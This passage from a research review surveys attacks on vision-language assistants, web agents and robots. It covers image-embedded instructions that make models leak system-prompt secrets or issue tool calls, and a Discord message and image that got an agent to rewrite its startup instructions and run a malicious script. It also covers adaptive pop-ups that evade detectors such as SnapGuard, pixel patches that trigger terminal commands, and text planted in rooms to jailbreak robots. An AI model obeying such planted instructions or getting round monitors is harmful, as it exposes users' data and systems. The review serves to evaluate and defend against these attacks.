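The researchers concluded that earlier attacks either relaxed at least one of these requirements or failed when retested on current models. They built two scenarios to test all four together, each with 100 questions about scanned documents. In the first, the system prompt contains private details about an invented person and an instruction not to reveal them. The attack succeeds if the answer includes one chosen detail. In the second, the model has a tool and an instruction to use it only when the user's request requires it. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the right function with exactly the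 right arguments, in its native tool-call format.

The researchers tried the attacks on three commercial and three open-weight models. Two gradient-based transfer attacks failed on all six models in both scenarios, even with no limit on how far they could change the pixels. One was the attack from *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, which uses open image encoders. The researchers built the other from three open VLMs, in case the first had failed because it handles only small images.

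A third gradient-based attack, CoTTA, reached 10% on tool calls with Gemini 3.1 Pro even though it made only faint changes to the image. This is another case of hardness inversion, since an attacker with no pixel limit could have submitted the same images. Ordinary written instructions in the image did somewhat better, reaching 18% on tool calls with Gemini, but never extracted private data from a commercial model.

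The new attack adds a line of text to the image containing an instruction to begin the answer in a particular way. A second language model rewrites the line based on the target's replies. The table shows how much each part of the method contributed on tool calls, then the full method's results on private data.

| Model | Tool calls, ordinary written instructions | Tool calls, new approach without search | Tool calls, with wordings that had worked before | Tool calls, full search | Private data, full search |
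|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 51% | 85% | 82% |

On the open-weight models, the new approach helped a lot even without a search. On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, almost all the success came from searching. The search tests 32 wordings per step for up to 50 steps, or 1,600 queries, and stops when one works. Successful searches took a median of 17 steps on Claude and 12 on GPT-5.5, but only one on Gemini. The success rates are per goal after many tries, whereas the older attacks had no feedback from the target. The improvement therefore comes partly from more attempts and more access, as well as from a better approach.

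Private data was easier to obtain from most models than a tool call, probably because any answer containing the chosen detail counts as a success, while one wrong character can spoil a tool call. A supplier would benefit from such a leak only if they could see the answer, which normally goes to the clerk, whereas a tool call can do damage without the attacker seeing anything.

The main test gives the attacker a considerable advantage because the search can use the same model and question as the victim. The researchers removed each of these advantages in turn, using tool calls as the test. Images prepared on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% and 85% for direct attacks. When the researchers kept the model but moved the successful wording to a different document and question, the rates were 30% and 56%. A supplier who can practise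 only on similar invoices would therefore succeed less often, but would keep much of the direct attack's success rate.

The supplier also has to get the scan past the clerk, and the line normally stands out at the top of the page. When the researchers blended it almost completely into the background, the attack's success rate fell from 47% to zero on both Claude and GPT-5.5, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini. An attentive clerk would therefore have a good chance of noticing an attack that works on Claude or GPT-5.5, though an attacker who searched specifically for text that works when faint might do better.

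Where the image appears in the conversation may also matter. These tests put it in the user's message, as when a clerk uploads a scan. The researchers expect the attack to be less effective when the image arrives as a tool's output, because developers train models to give tool outputs less authority than user messages.

### Adding an image to a text attack

The same researchers also tested an attacker who can send both text and an image. They simulated OpenClaw, an AI agent that its owner can connect to a channel on the chat service Discord. The attacker is a stranger in that channel. The software wraps the stranger's messages in warnings, in addition to the agent's general warnings about outside material.

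The attacker wanted the agent to overwrite a file of standing instructions that it loads every time it starts. A successful change could give the attacker permissions that last until someone notices. The researchers tried 100 versions of this goal and required the agent to make the exact tool call and write nothing else, since an extra message might alert people in the channel.

| Model running the agent | Text alone | Text and image |
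|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

They then sent one of the images, with a text message, to a real OpenClaw agent and got it to download and run a malicious script.

The agent test is separate from the image-only results because the attacker also writes the accompanying message, and no honest user's question competes with the attack. It shows that adding images can make an attack much stronger, but the image may not account for all of the 90-point difference on GPT-5.5. The text-only search began with invented conversations, while the image used the approach from *Repeat-After-Me*. A text search that began with the same approach might have succeeded more often.

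### Weak attacks or a weak attacker?

Claude Opus 4.7 failed in 47% and 90% of cases in the two scenarios once the researchers searched properly, but a tester using only the older attacks would have reported that an image-only attacker could do nothing to it in either one. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that seven fixed injection templates shown as images never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 in two benchmarks. Their tasks differed from those in *Repeat-After-Me*, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a tester would have been wrong to conclude from the zeros that these models ignore instructions in images.

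However, an attacker who controls only the image is also in a weaker position. Zhang and colleagues used the models' bias towards text to build a defence that converts all untrusted text into plain images before the model reads it. They attacked it with reinforcement learning, a language-model agent and, on some tasks, seven human experts who spent 144 hours in total. They used two benchmarks. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the best attack on the first succeeded 98.2% of the time without the defence and 10.7% with it, and on the second 97.6% without it and 9.5% with it. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rates fell from 100% to 17.8% and from 83.3% to 31.0%. These attackers had adapted to the images, so losing the text channel probably did make their attacks much less effective.

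The defence wouldn't stop the supplier in the invoice example, whose attack is already an image. It covers attackers who choose only the words, which the defender's software then lays out. A supplier can also choose the size, position and colour of the words, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their method's scope.

Early attacks that had no success under this threat model therefore failed both because the attacker was at a real disadvantage and because the attacks were poor. Only the disadvantage offers lasting protection, and it is similarly hard to tell whether new defences against image attacks are strong or have only faced weak attacks. In *Repeat-After-Me*, the most consistent defence extracted the text from the image and gave it to the model between warnings not to follow it. This reduced the success rate on tool calls to 21% for GPT-5.5, 6% for Claude Opus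 4.7 and 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the researchers had optimised those images against undefended models, and they did not repeat the search with the defence in place.

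## What can an attacker do who controls only part of a web page or a room?

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let an attacker search for successful attacks with each defence in place. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, covers web agents, which carry out a user's tasks on websites by clicking and typing. Like the stranger in the invoice example, the attacker controls only part of a page. They can show a pop-up there and control the page its button opens, but can't send the agent a message or change the user's request.

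### A pop-up with an ordinary request

The pop-ups look like everyday notices. Two are checks that the visitor is human, two are sign-in prompts, and two are prompts to allow notifications or add a browser extension. Nothing on the screen reveals the attacker's aim, because the button's destination appears only in the page's code. Clicking the button immediately requests a file, opens a sign-in form, or opens a permission page. Six pop-ups, three outcomes and ten websites make 180 combinations.

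The researchers built each combination for two kinds of agent, for a total of 360 pages. Computer-use agents see only screenshots and choose where on the screen to click. Browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. Both kinds ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and were given tasks such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television.

AdaptiveVPI measures how far each attack gets:

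- **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement:** the agent clicks, types or otherwise interacts with that page.
- **Compromise:** the agent requests the file, types into the sign-in form or grants the permission.

A program determines all three from web addresses, the agent's actions and server logs, so the results don't depend on a language-model judge. If a defence raises an alarm, later actions don't count. The download attack has no landing page and counts only towards compromise, so the compromise rate can be higher than the engagement rate.

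Without these stages, a tester could credit a defence for attacks that failed for other reasons. Browser-use agents with no defence always reached the attacker's page, but in 15.3% of runs they did nothing there. The figure was the same with three detectors that never raised an alarm. Zhang and colleagues saw a larger gap with pop-ups from an older benchmark, VPI-Bench, where the browser-use agent tried to follow the planted instructions in 98.8% of runs but finished the harmful task in only 35.1%. It usually uploaded a file successfully, but almost never completed attacks that also required it to delete or edit one.

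### What knowing the defence adds

The researchers first tested the pages as they were, with an attacker who didn't know the defence. They then gave the attacker a description of the defence's inputs and rules, and up to ten trials against the defended agent. After each trial, the attacker saw the defence's explanation or the agent's response, but never the defence's weights or gradients. A language model used this feedback to rewrite the pop-up in at most 51 words and to choose the backgrounds of the attacker's pages. The researchers ran the selected page three more times to measure its success.

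The table shows compromise rates for four of the defences and the averages for all of them.

| Defence | How it works | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.3% | Not reported | 92.0% | Not reported |
| SnapGuard | Checks the screenshot's visual statistics and wording | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Compares each action with the user's task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
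| In-Context Defense | Gives the agent examples of cautious reasoning | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | Uses a model trained to recognise malicious pages | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Average of all defences | | 81.4% | 91.99% | 78.2% | 91.87% |

Adapting the attack raised its success rate by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 11 defence configurations for browser-use agents and 13.7 points across 10 for computer-use agents. Most of the defences had barely reduced the success of the fixed pages, so adapting the attack could add little against them.

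Against the three silent detectors, the success rate on browser-use agents also rose, from 89.3% to between 94.3% and 95.9%. These detectors raised no alarms to avoid, so the search must have found pop-ups that worked better on the agent itself. Knowledge of the defence probably explains much more of the gain against SnapGuard, where success rose by 65 percentage points on browser-use agents and 54 on computer-use agents.

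Against the fixed attacks, nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a check on visual complexity, which pages with few elements tended to fail. Computer-use agents reached the attacker's page in 76.7% of runs, but SnapGuard always intervened before they interacted with it. The adaptive attacker, who could see SnapGuard's measurements, put a screenshot of the real website behind the form, and engagement with the page rose from zero to 83.3%.

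Other defences worked better where they were designed with the attacker's goal in mind. DeAction limited the compromise rate of browser-use agents to 43.3% on permission pages, but the rate averaged about 90% for the other two goals. In-Context Defense, which includes examples of refusing to enter a password, limited the rate for computer-use agents to 46.7% on sign-in pages. The benchmark fixes the goal for each page, but a real attacker who knew the defence could choose a goal that it handled badly.

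Older tests would have overstated how well some of these defences work. SnapGuard, DeAction and both versions of WARD each cut the compromise rate of browser-use agents to zero on VPI-Bench pop-ups, which openly stated the harmful task. But WARD-2B let through 87.0% of AdaptiveVPI's attacks, which looked like ordinary requests, even before the attacker adapted.

An attacker who also wrote the user's request could raise the average in these results by about eight points at most, since it can't exceed 100%. A short pop-up and ten rounds of feedback were therefore nearly as effective as full input control could be, much as adaptive attacks on text defences had suggested.

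The rates may be high partly because of the set-up. Each website is a screenshot with a one-button pop-up on top, so the agent has fewer ways to continue its task than on a live site. The sign-in test counts any typed text, whether or not it is a real password. But the researchers note that a ten-round search doesn't give an upper bound on what attackers could achieve.

An attacker may not need access to the target agent. The researchers took pages that had worked on Qwen in at least two of three runs and used them unchanged on two other models, Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Average compromise rates were between 83.9% and 94.7%. An attacker could therefore practise on a private copy of an agent with the same defence.

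Retraining WARD-2B on the attack pages reduced the compromise rate to zero, but it also raised the false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from 1.1% to 76.7% for browser-use agents and to 38.9% for computer-use agents. The zero rate was measured on fixed pages like those used in training, so it doesn't show how the new version would fare against another adaptive search.

### From a picture to a command

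*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker with a harder goal, which is to use a picture on a web page to make an agent open a terminal and run a harmful command while it works on a harmless task. The picture contains no readable instructions. The attacker has the weights of the agent's model and uses gradients to train a patch of 700 by 500 pixels, changing each pixel's value by up to about 32 out of 255.

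The researchers chose 15 goals, such as copying a private key, changing a configuration file or deleting a folder of course notes. They combined each goal with two pages and four harmless tasks, then tested five open models on every combination, for 600 cases in total. An attack counted as fully successful only if the command changed the computer as intended.

| Model | Model writes the command | Software recognises the action | Command has its intended effect |
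|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

Success is high at the first stage because the attacker trains each patch on the target model, using screenshots of the same pages. This also makes the patch fragile. In a separate test, it worked in 11 of 12 cases at its original position but in none of 96 cases at eight other positions. On a real website, a different window size or a new banner could move the patch.

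More attacks fail when the agent's software tries to turn the model's text into an action, because the software requires a particular format and Aguvis often produced explanations or broken fragments of a command. Rendering, cropping and compression on the live page also alter the patch, so one that worked on stored screenshots may not work in the browser.

Even a valid action can fail if the agent types into the wrong window, performs the steps in the wrong order or lacks the necessary permission. EvoCUA's output passed the format check in 60 cases, but the command took effect in only eight. Qwen3.5-4B succeeded in 67 of 80. The researchers don't fully explain this difference. Qwen3.5-9B used the same software as Qwen3.5-4B but did much worse, so the software alone can't explain the 4B model's high rate.

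The attack never fully succeeded against UI-TARS, but this is poor evidence that the agent resists it, because UI-TARS wrote the attacker's command every time and then clicked in the wrong place or repeated actions. A version better at using a computer might carry out more of the same commands. The attack may also have been easier because all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal.

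The attacker in *AgentHijack* had access to the model's weights and succeeded in 20% of cases, while the attacker in AdaptiveVPI did not and succeeded in about 92%. These rates can't be compared directly because the attackers' goals differ too much. A website might reasonably require signing in, but copying a private key has nothing to do with the user's task. Still, the contrast fits the results for single-image attacks on assistants, where readable words often worked better than altered pixels.

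### Instructions on a wall

A robot that plans with a vision-language model can read text in its surroundings. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can't speak or type to the robot but can write, stick or project a short text onto a surface it will see. They call this an indirect environmental jailbreak.

The tests used 544 views of simulated kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, with 3,957 harmful tasks such as breaking objects, injuring living things or invading someone's privacy. The attack, Shawshank, uses a language model to write a short instruction and revise it over up to ten rounds. It tests each version on a stand-in model, so the attacker never has to query the target. Software then pastes the text onto the simulated view, and the tests used no real walls or robots.

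Shawshank succeeded 75% of the time on Qwen3-VL, 59% on GPT-4o and 56% on Gemini 2.0. The rates were lower on DeepSeek-VL2 (32%), GLM-4.5 (30%) and Claude 3.5 (21%). The stand-in came from the same family as Qwen3-VL, which may help explain why that model was the most vulnerable. Success on Qwen3-VL varied little with where the text appeared, ranging from 73.6% on walls to 75.2% on the ground.

Writing an instruction in the room worked better than typing it. On Qwen3-VL, the plain harmful instruction succeeded 29% of the time as a typed message and 57% as part of the scene. The most successful typed jailbreak, which disguised the request with a cipher, reached 68%, still below Shawshank's 75%. The proof that full control covers weaker attackers still holds, because a user could upload a picture of the same room. But a tester who tried only typed jailbreaks would have reported an "upper bound"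 lower than the success rate an attacker could reach by writing in the room.

The attacker had a large advantage because the robot receives no other instruction in the jailbreak threat model, so the text on the wall didn't have to compete with a user's request. In contrast, the models in *Render Before Reading* usually followed typed text when it conflicted with words in an image.

In a separate test, researchers gave the robot a harmless task and placed text in the scene to stop it. Qwen3-VL's rate of successful plans fell from 60% to 14%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 13%. An attacker can therefore disrupt a robot that already has a task, but this test doesn't show how often the attacker could make it do something harmful instead.

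Existing defences gave partial protection. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, reduced Shawshank's success rate to 52%, and a defence called SAP reduced it to 65%.

### Altering what the camera sees

Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, compared 12 attack methods on 13 vision-language models. They used 832 questions about scenes from seven areas, including driving and robot manipulation. A model might have to judge which way a robot's gripper will move. The attacker prepares each case with other models and gets one attempt, with no feedback from the target.

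Any wrong answer counts as a successful attack, so the baseline for the success rates is the 32.9% of questions that the models got wrong without an attack.

| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| PromptInject | The text of the question | 64.8% |
| Chain-of-Attack | Faint changes across the whole image | 54.6% |
| FigStep | An extra image containing misleading text | 49.4% |
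| ImageMix | A visible blend of the scene with another image | 44.8% |
| PhysPatch | Faint changes to selected parts of the scene | 33.0% |
| No attack | Nothing | 32.9% |

An attacker who can only alter the room couldn't use most of these methods. PromptInject changes the user's words, and Chain-of-Attack changes every part of the camera's image. PhysPatch, the closest to a printed patch, had almost no effect.

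That result doesn't show that a real poster would be harmless. PhysPatch limited each pixel change to 16 steps out of 255, but someone putting up a poster can print any colours they like. The attacker also couldn't learn from the target's answers. Removing the pixel limit and allowing feedback would test the physical attacker more fairly.

Lou and colleagues applied every attack digitally. As a partial check, they rotated and resized images and changed their brightness for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. They measured how much each attack increased the rate of the intended wrong answer compared with no attack. After these changes, FigStep kept 99% of its increase, which suggests that readable text could survive being photographed. One attack based on faint pixel changes kept 71%, while Chain-of-Attack became slightly stronger.

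A wrong answer isn't always dangerous. For the driving and manipulation questions, human annotators judged that acting on the attacker's chosen answer would be unsafe in 50.6% of cases.

### One object in the wrong place

An attacker can also cause an accident without giving the robot any message. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The attacker leaves the instruction unchanged and adds one ordinary object to the scene, such as a knife on the bowl that the robot has to pick up or a wine bottle beside the arm's path. The attack succeeds if the robot does something unsafe with or because of the object, such as grasping the knife or knocking over the bottle.

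The researchers first place the object where the arm usually moves or grasps. If nothing goes wrong, they shift it towards the relevant point on the arm's latest path:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha\,\frac{x^{*}-p_k}{\|x^{*}-p_k\|}$$

Here $p_k$ is the object's position in round $k$, and $\alpha$ is the distance moved, normally one centimetre. For a collision, $x^{*}$ is the point where the arm came closest to the object. For an unintended grasp, $x^{*}$ is the nearest point where the gripper closed. If the new position is physically impossible, the search halves the step. The attacker needs to see how the robot moves but doesn't need its model's weights.

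Within ten rounds, the attack succeeded 64.9% of the time on OpenVLA and between 89.9% and 95.5% of the time on the other five models. Accidents that required a chain of events, such as a robot turning on a stove and then putting a flammable book on it, were harder to cause on OpenVLA. In the four groups of tests with such chains, the attack's success rate on OpenVLA ranged from 23% to 28%.

These rates count the best of several attempts, because the search stops at the first accident. A robot's movements vary between runs, so the same arrangement may not cause an accident again. When the researchers reused arrangements that had worked on a model, a single new trial on that model ended in an accident only about 46% to 71% of the time.

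More capable robots tended to have more accidents. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of its tasks in ordinary scenes, and an improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1%. The attack succeeded on OpenVLA-OFT 90.5% of the time, about 26 points more often than on OpenVLA. This may be because a more capable arm follows its intended path more reliably and therefore hits the object more often. Most unsafe behaviour happened while the robot was working on its task, rather than after it had broken down.

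*RedVLA* also tests physical robots. Two models controlled Franka robot arms in three tasks that they normally completed more than 90% of the time. The researchers put a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path, and ran ten trials per task. The robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials.

A guard that reads a robot model's internal activity reduced the attack's success rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones. It also lowered the robot's success rate at ordinary tasks by about 4 and 10 points, respectively.

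### Which limits would a real attacker face?

The five studies restrict their attackers in different ways.

| Study | What the attacker may change | Knowledge and feedback | What the attacker may not do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveVPI | A pop-up's words and page backgrounds | The defence's rules and ten trials | Alter individual pixels or change the goal | About 92% |
| *AgentHijack* | One picture at a fixed place on a page | The model's weights, but no feedback from the live agent | Use readable instructions or large pixel changes | 20% |
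| Shawshank | A short text in the room | Feedback from a stand-in model | Speak or type to the robot | 21% to 75% |
| *REDPHYS*, PhysPatch | Selected parts of one image | Other models, but no feedback from the target | Make large pixel changes | No clear effect |
| *RedVLA* | The position of one object | The robot's movements over ten rounds | Change the instruction or add more objects | 65% to 96% |

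Assuming that these attackers can't change the user's instruction is realistic, since a stranger who buys an advertisement or enters a room normally can't. White-box access is realistic in *AgentHijack* because anyone can download the models, but the attacker would need another method against a closed model. Ten trials against a defended agent are easy to arrange if the defence is public, but harder if a company keeps it private and watches for repeated attacks.

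Other limits mainly make the experiments easier to run or compare. A real attacker could choose a different payload for AdaptiveVPI's pop-up, print a brighter patch than PhysPatch allows, or leave several objects in a robot's way. Removing these limits could raise the success rates. But some simplifications help the attacker, such as the pop-up with only one button, the tasks that already require a terminal, and the robot with no competing instruction.

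How much of the scene an attacker controls is a poor guide to success. Chain-of-Attack could change every pixel in the camera's image, yet it raised the error rate by only 22 points. AdaptiveVPI's attacker had 51 words and a choice of backgrounds. The two highest results in the table came from attackers who could watch the target system respond and try again. The tasks differ too much to prove that feedback caused the higher results, but the SnapGuard results also suggest that it helps. The attacker's success rate on browser-use agents rose from 15.9% to 80.6%, even though the attacker controlled the same pop-up and landing page.

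## How do worst-case results relate to harm in the real world?

AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups compromised web agents about 92% of the time, but they would hurt nobody if no one put them on a real website. A success rate gives the chance that an attack works once somebody has launched it. To estimate harm, evaluators also need to know how many people will try, how long they will persist, what use they can make of the result, and what else might stop them. A simple way to combine these is

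$$H = N \times s \times u \times (1-b) \times L$$

Here $H$ is the expected loss per year and $N$ is the number of people who try. A share $s$ of them get a forbidden answer before they give up or lose their accounts. A share $u$ of those answers let the attacker do something they couldn't have done otherwise. Other safeguards, such as a bank's fraud checks, stop a share $b$ of the remaining attacks, and $L$ is the average loss from each one that succeeds.

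Red-teaming can estimate only $s$, and only if the testers have about the same skill, patience and access as real attackers. The true worst-case rate is a weaker guide to $s$. If no input achieves an attacker's goal, $s$ is zero, but otherwise it can be anything from almost zero to 100%.

### Two models with the same worst-case rate

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, two companies offer assistants that should refuse to write fraudulent payment requests. For every such request, some wording gets past each assistant, so both have a true worst-case rate of 100%. Each year, 10,000 people try to misuse each assistant, making 20 tries each. A single try works 5% of the time on Assistant A and 0.05% of the time on Assistant B. Each person's chance of succeeding at least once is then about 64% on A and 1% on B.

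| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who get a forbidden answer | 64% | 1% |
| Share of answers good enough for a fraud | 50% | 20% |
| Share of frauds that other safeguards miss | 80% | 25% |
| Successful frauds per year | 2,560 | 5 |
| Loss at $2,000 per fraud | $5.12 million | $10,000 |

The expected loss is 512 times higher for A, and a worst-case test can't tell the two apart.

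Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the 1% who get past Assistant B may be the most skilled attackers and so also better at fraud. If 80% of the answers they got were good enough and banks missed 75% of their frauds, B would cause 60 frauds a year instead of five.

The number of people who attempt an attack depends on what it costs. If each try costs 50 cents in time and fees, a successful fraud costs the attacker about $25 with Assistant A and $20,000 with Assistant B. Few people would spend $20,000 to steal $2,000. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of practical cybersecurity as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain.

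Query fees alone do little to deter attackers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so 1,000 tries with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out would cost $28. An attacker's main expenses are more likely to be labour and replacing banned accounts.

### Is a jailbroken answer any use?

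Judges of jailbreaks usually check whether an answer looks harmful, because nobody can safely test whether instructions for a bomb are correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then used eight jailbreaks to get the answers anyway and checked how many were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

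$$\text{tax} = \frac{a_{base}-a_{jail}}{a_{base}}$$

Here $a_{base}$ is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and $a_{jail}$ is its accuracy when a jailbreak succeeds. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. In the math tests, all the jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

The jailbreak tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, probably matters more for long technical procedures than for a phishing email, which can contain a mistake and still work. If a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 90% of the time, it gets the whole procedure right about 35% of the time. At 80% per step, this falls to about 11%.

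Developers also measure usefulness directly, by giving people a model and a difficult task. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of one such test from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the developer's report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In one scenario, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions produced with another Claude model, Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so although the model saved people a lot of work, it didn't give them a plan that was likely to succeed.

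### What real attackers do

Tests that give an attacker full control of inputs often involve a search that few real attackers would attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues studied web pages that had evaded a machine-learning phishing detector. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the study examined 100 pages that might have been deliberate attacks and found simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that real attackers don't compute gradients.

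Bullwinkel and colleagues reached a similar view at Microsoft, whose red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. They found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. One vision-language model usually refused to produce illegal content when the team asked in text, but often complied when they wrote the instructions over an image.

Other attacks depended on the software around the model. One team used prompts in a language with little training data to find the names of a product's internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. In another product, an outdated video component let a specially made file reach the company's internal resources. That flaw was outside the language model, so the model's attack success rate would not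 have included it.

In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cyber red-teaming, because attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software flaws, and none of the cyber papers described exploiting an AI component.

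A system can be insecure even if each component is secure by itself, and suitable controls can make a system secure despite an insecure component. Assistant B's company could accept a 100% worst-case rate if a separate program prevented any payment to an unapproved account.

Some researchers object that AI differs too much from ordinary software for cybersecurity's procedures to fit. For example, software engineers can often fix a flaw with a small code change, while many known weaknesses of AI models have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity also deals with flaws that can't be fully fixed. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, so the industry blocks known exploits where it can, makes attacks harder to carry out and adds other layers of protection.

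These critics still use worst-case reasoning when they design systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output and reveal any private information it has received. This assumption helps designers decide what an invoice assistant may do without supervision, but it doesn't help them estimate how often suppliers will try to exploit the assistant.

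### Harm without an attacker

An ordinary user can also get a harmful answer by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than giving the same answer to someone who worked to obtain it, yet most safety research assumes a hostile user. Their team has tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, including those who have lost a loved one or talk about self-harm. In another test, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying either person's gender. They generated 50 images per prompt and labelled them by hand to look for gender stereotypes.

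For accidents, $N$ is the number of people who use the product normally, which can be far larger than the number of attackers. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of a million conversations with distressed users, it does so 1,000 times. Fifty attackers who always succeed would get only 50 harmful answers. A test with full input control could find a 100% success rate for the attackers and miss the dangerous advice given to distressed users, because its inputs don't resemble normal use.

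### What a company can do after release

A company that runs its own model can watch how people use it. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) distinguish the model from the product built on it, and both from the wider system, which includes the users, staff and monitoring. They argue that researchers should test the whole system. A realistic attack on a hosted model should also assume a limited number of queries, since the company may ban an attacker who openly sends repeated harmful requests.

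Assistant B's risk is low partly because its company bans users after 20 tries. If the company banned nobody and everyone persisted for 1,000 tries, the share who got a forbidden answer would rise from 1% to 39%. An attacker with 50 accounts could also make 1,000 tries, even if each account was banned after 20. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend research on detecting people who open many accounts and on verifying users' identities.

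Monitoring helps most when harm builds up over many requests. If a few people make most of the harmful requests, banning them can prevent a lot of damage, even when staff review the conversations later. But a ban can't undo a catastrophic answer that someone has already received. Wang and colleagues limit their argument to cases where one failure would not be disastrous, and they note that one set of bioweapon instructions may matter more than a hundred minor violations. For the gravest harms, the worst case under full control of inputs still matters even if very few people have the skill to reach it.

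A monitor can also fail, so Wang and colleagues want red teams to try to complete harmful tasks without setting it off. They also recommend testing each safeguard separately, because a strong one can hide a weakness in another.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes independent tests of OpenAI's model for biological risks, using versions with different safeguards. One test measures whether a model refuses to help people evade screening. An early version with the outer biological classifiers switched off rarely refused. Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout the assessment, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test, even with its outer classifiers off.

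### Difficult attacks can spread

A person who finds an attack can share it with others, who only have to copy a message and don't need the first attacker's skill and patience. Finding a wording that works on Assistant B costs about $1,000. If the wording works 100 times, it leads to about five successful frauds at roughly $200 each, well below the $2,000 the attacker gains.

If someone posted a wording that worked for 90% of attackers, Assistant B would cause 450 frauds a year instead of five. If the company blocked that wording after a week, the total for the year would be about 14. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly the company notices and responds.

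Bullwinkel and colleagues report that jailbreaks written by hand circulate much more widely on online forums than strings produced by methods such as GCG. This supports the view that attackers share methods, but also the critics' claim that they prefer simple ones. However, software is making complicated attacks easy to run. Microsoft's free red-teaming toolkit, PyRIT, includes automated attacks that rewrite a prompt after each refusal. Kurakin and colleagues' results also suggest that better software makes attacks easier, since a stronger attacking model broke systems that weaker ones could not break in the same number of attempts.

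Defences are improving too, so these results don't show that attacks on the newest products are getting easier overall. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An unchanged model can only get easier to attack as people find new methods, but each new model may block some of those methods.

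The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how little time a company may have to respond. According to Quartz (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had spent thousands of hours testing the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said none had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many different requests. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after the launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

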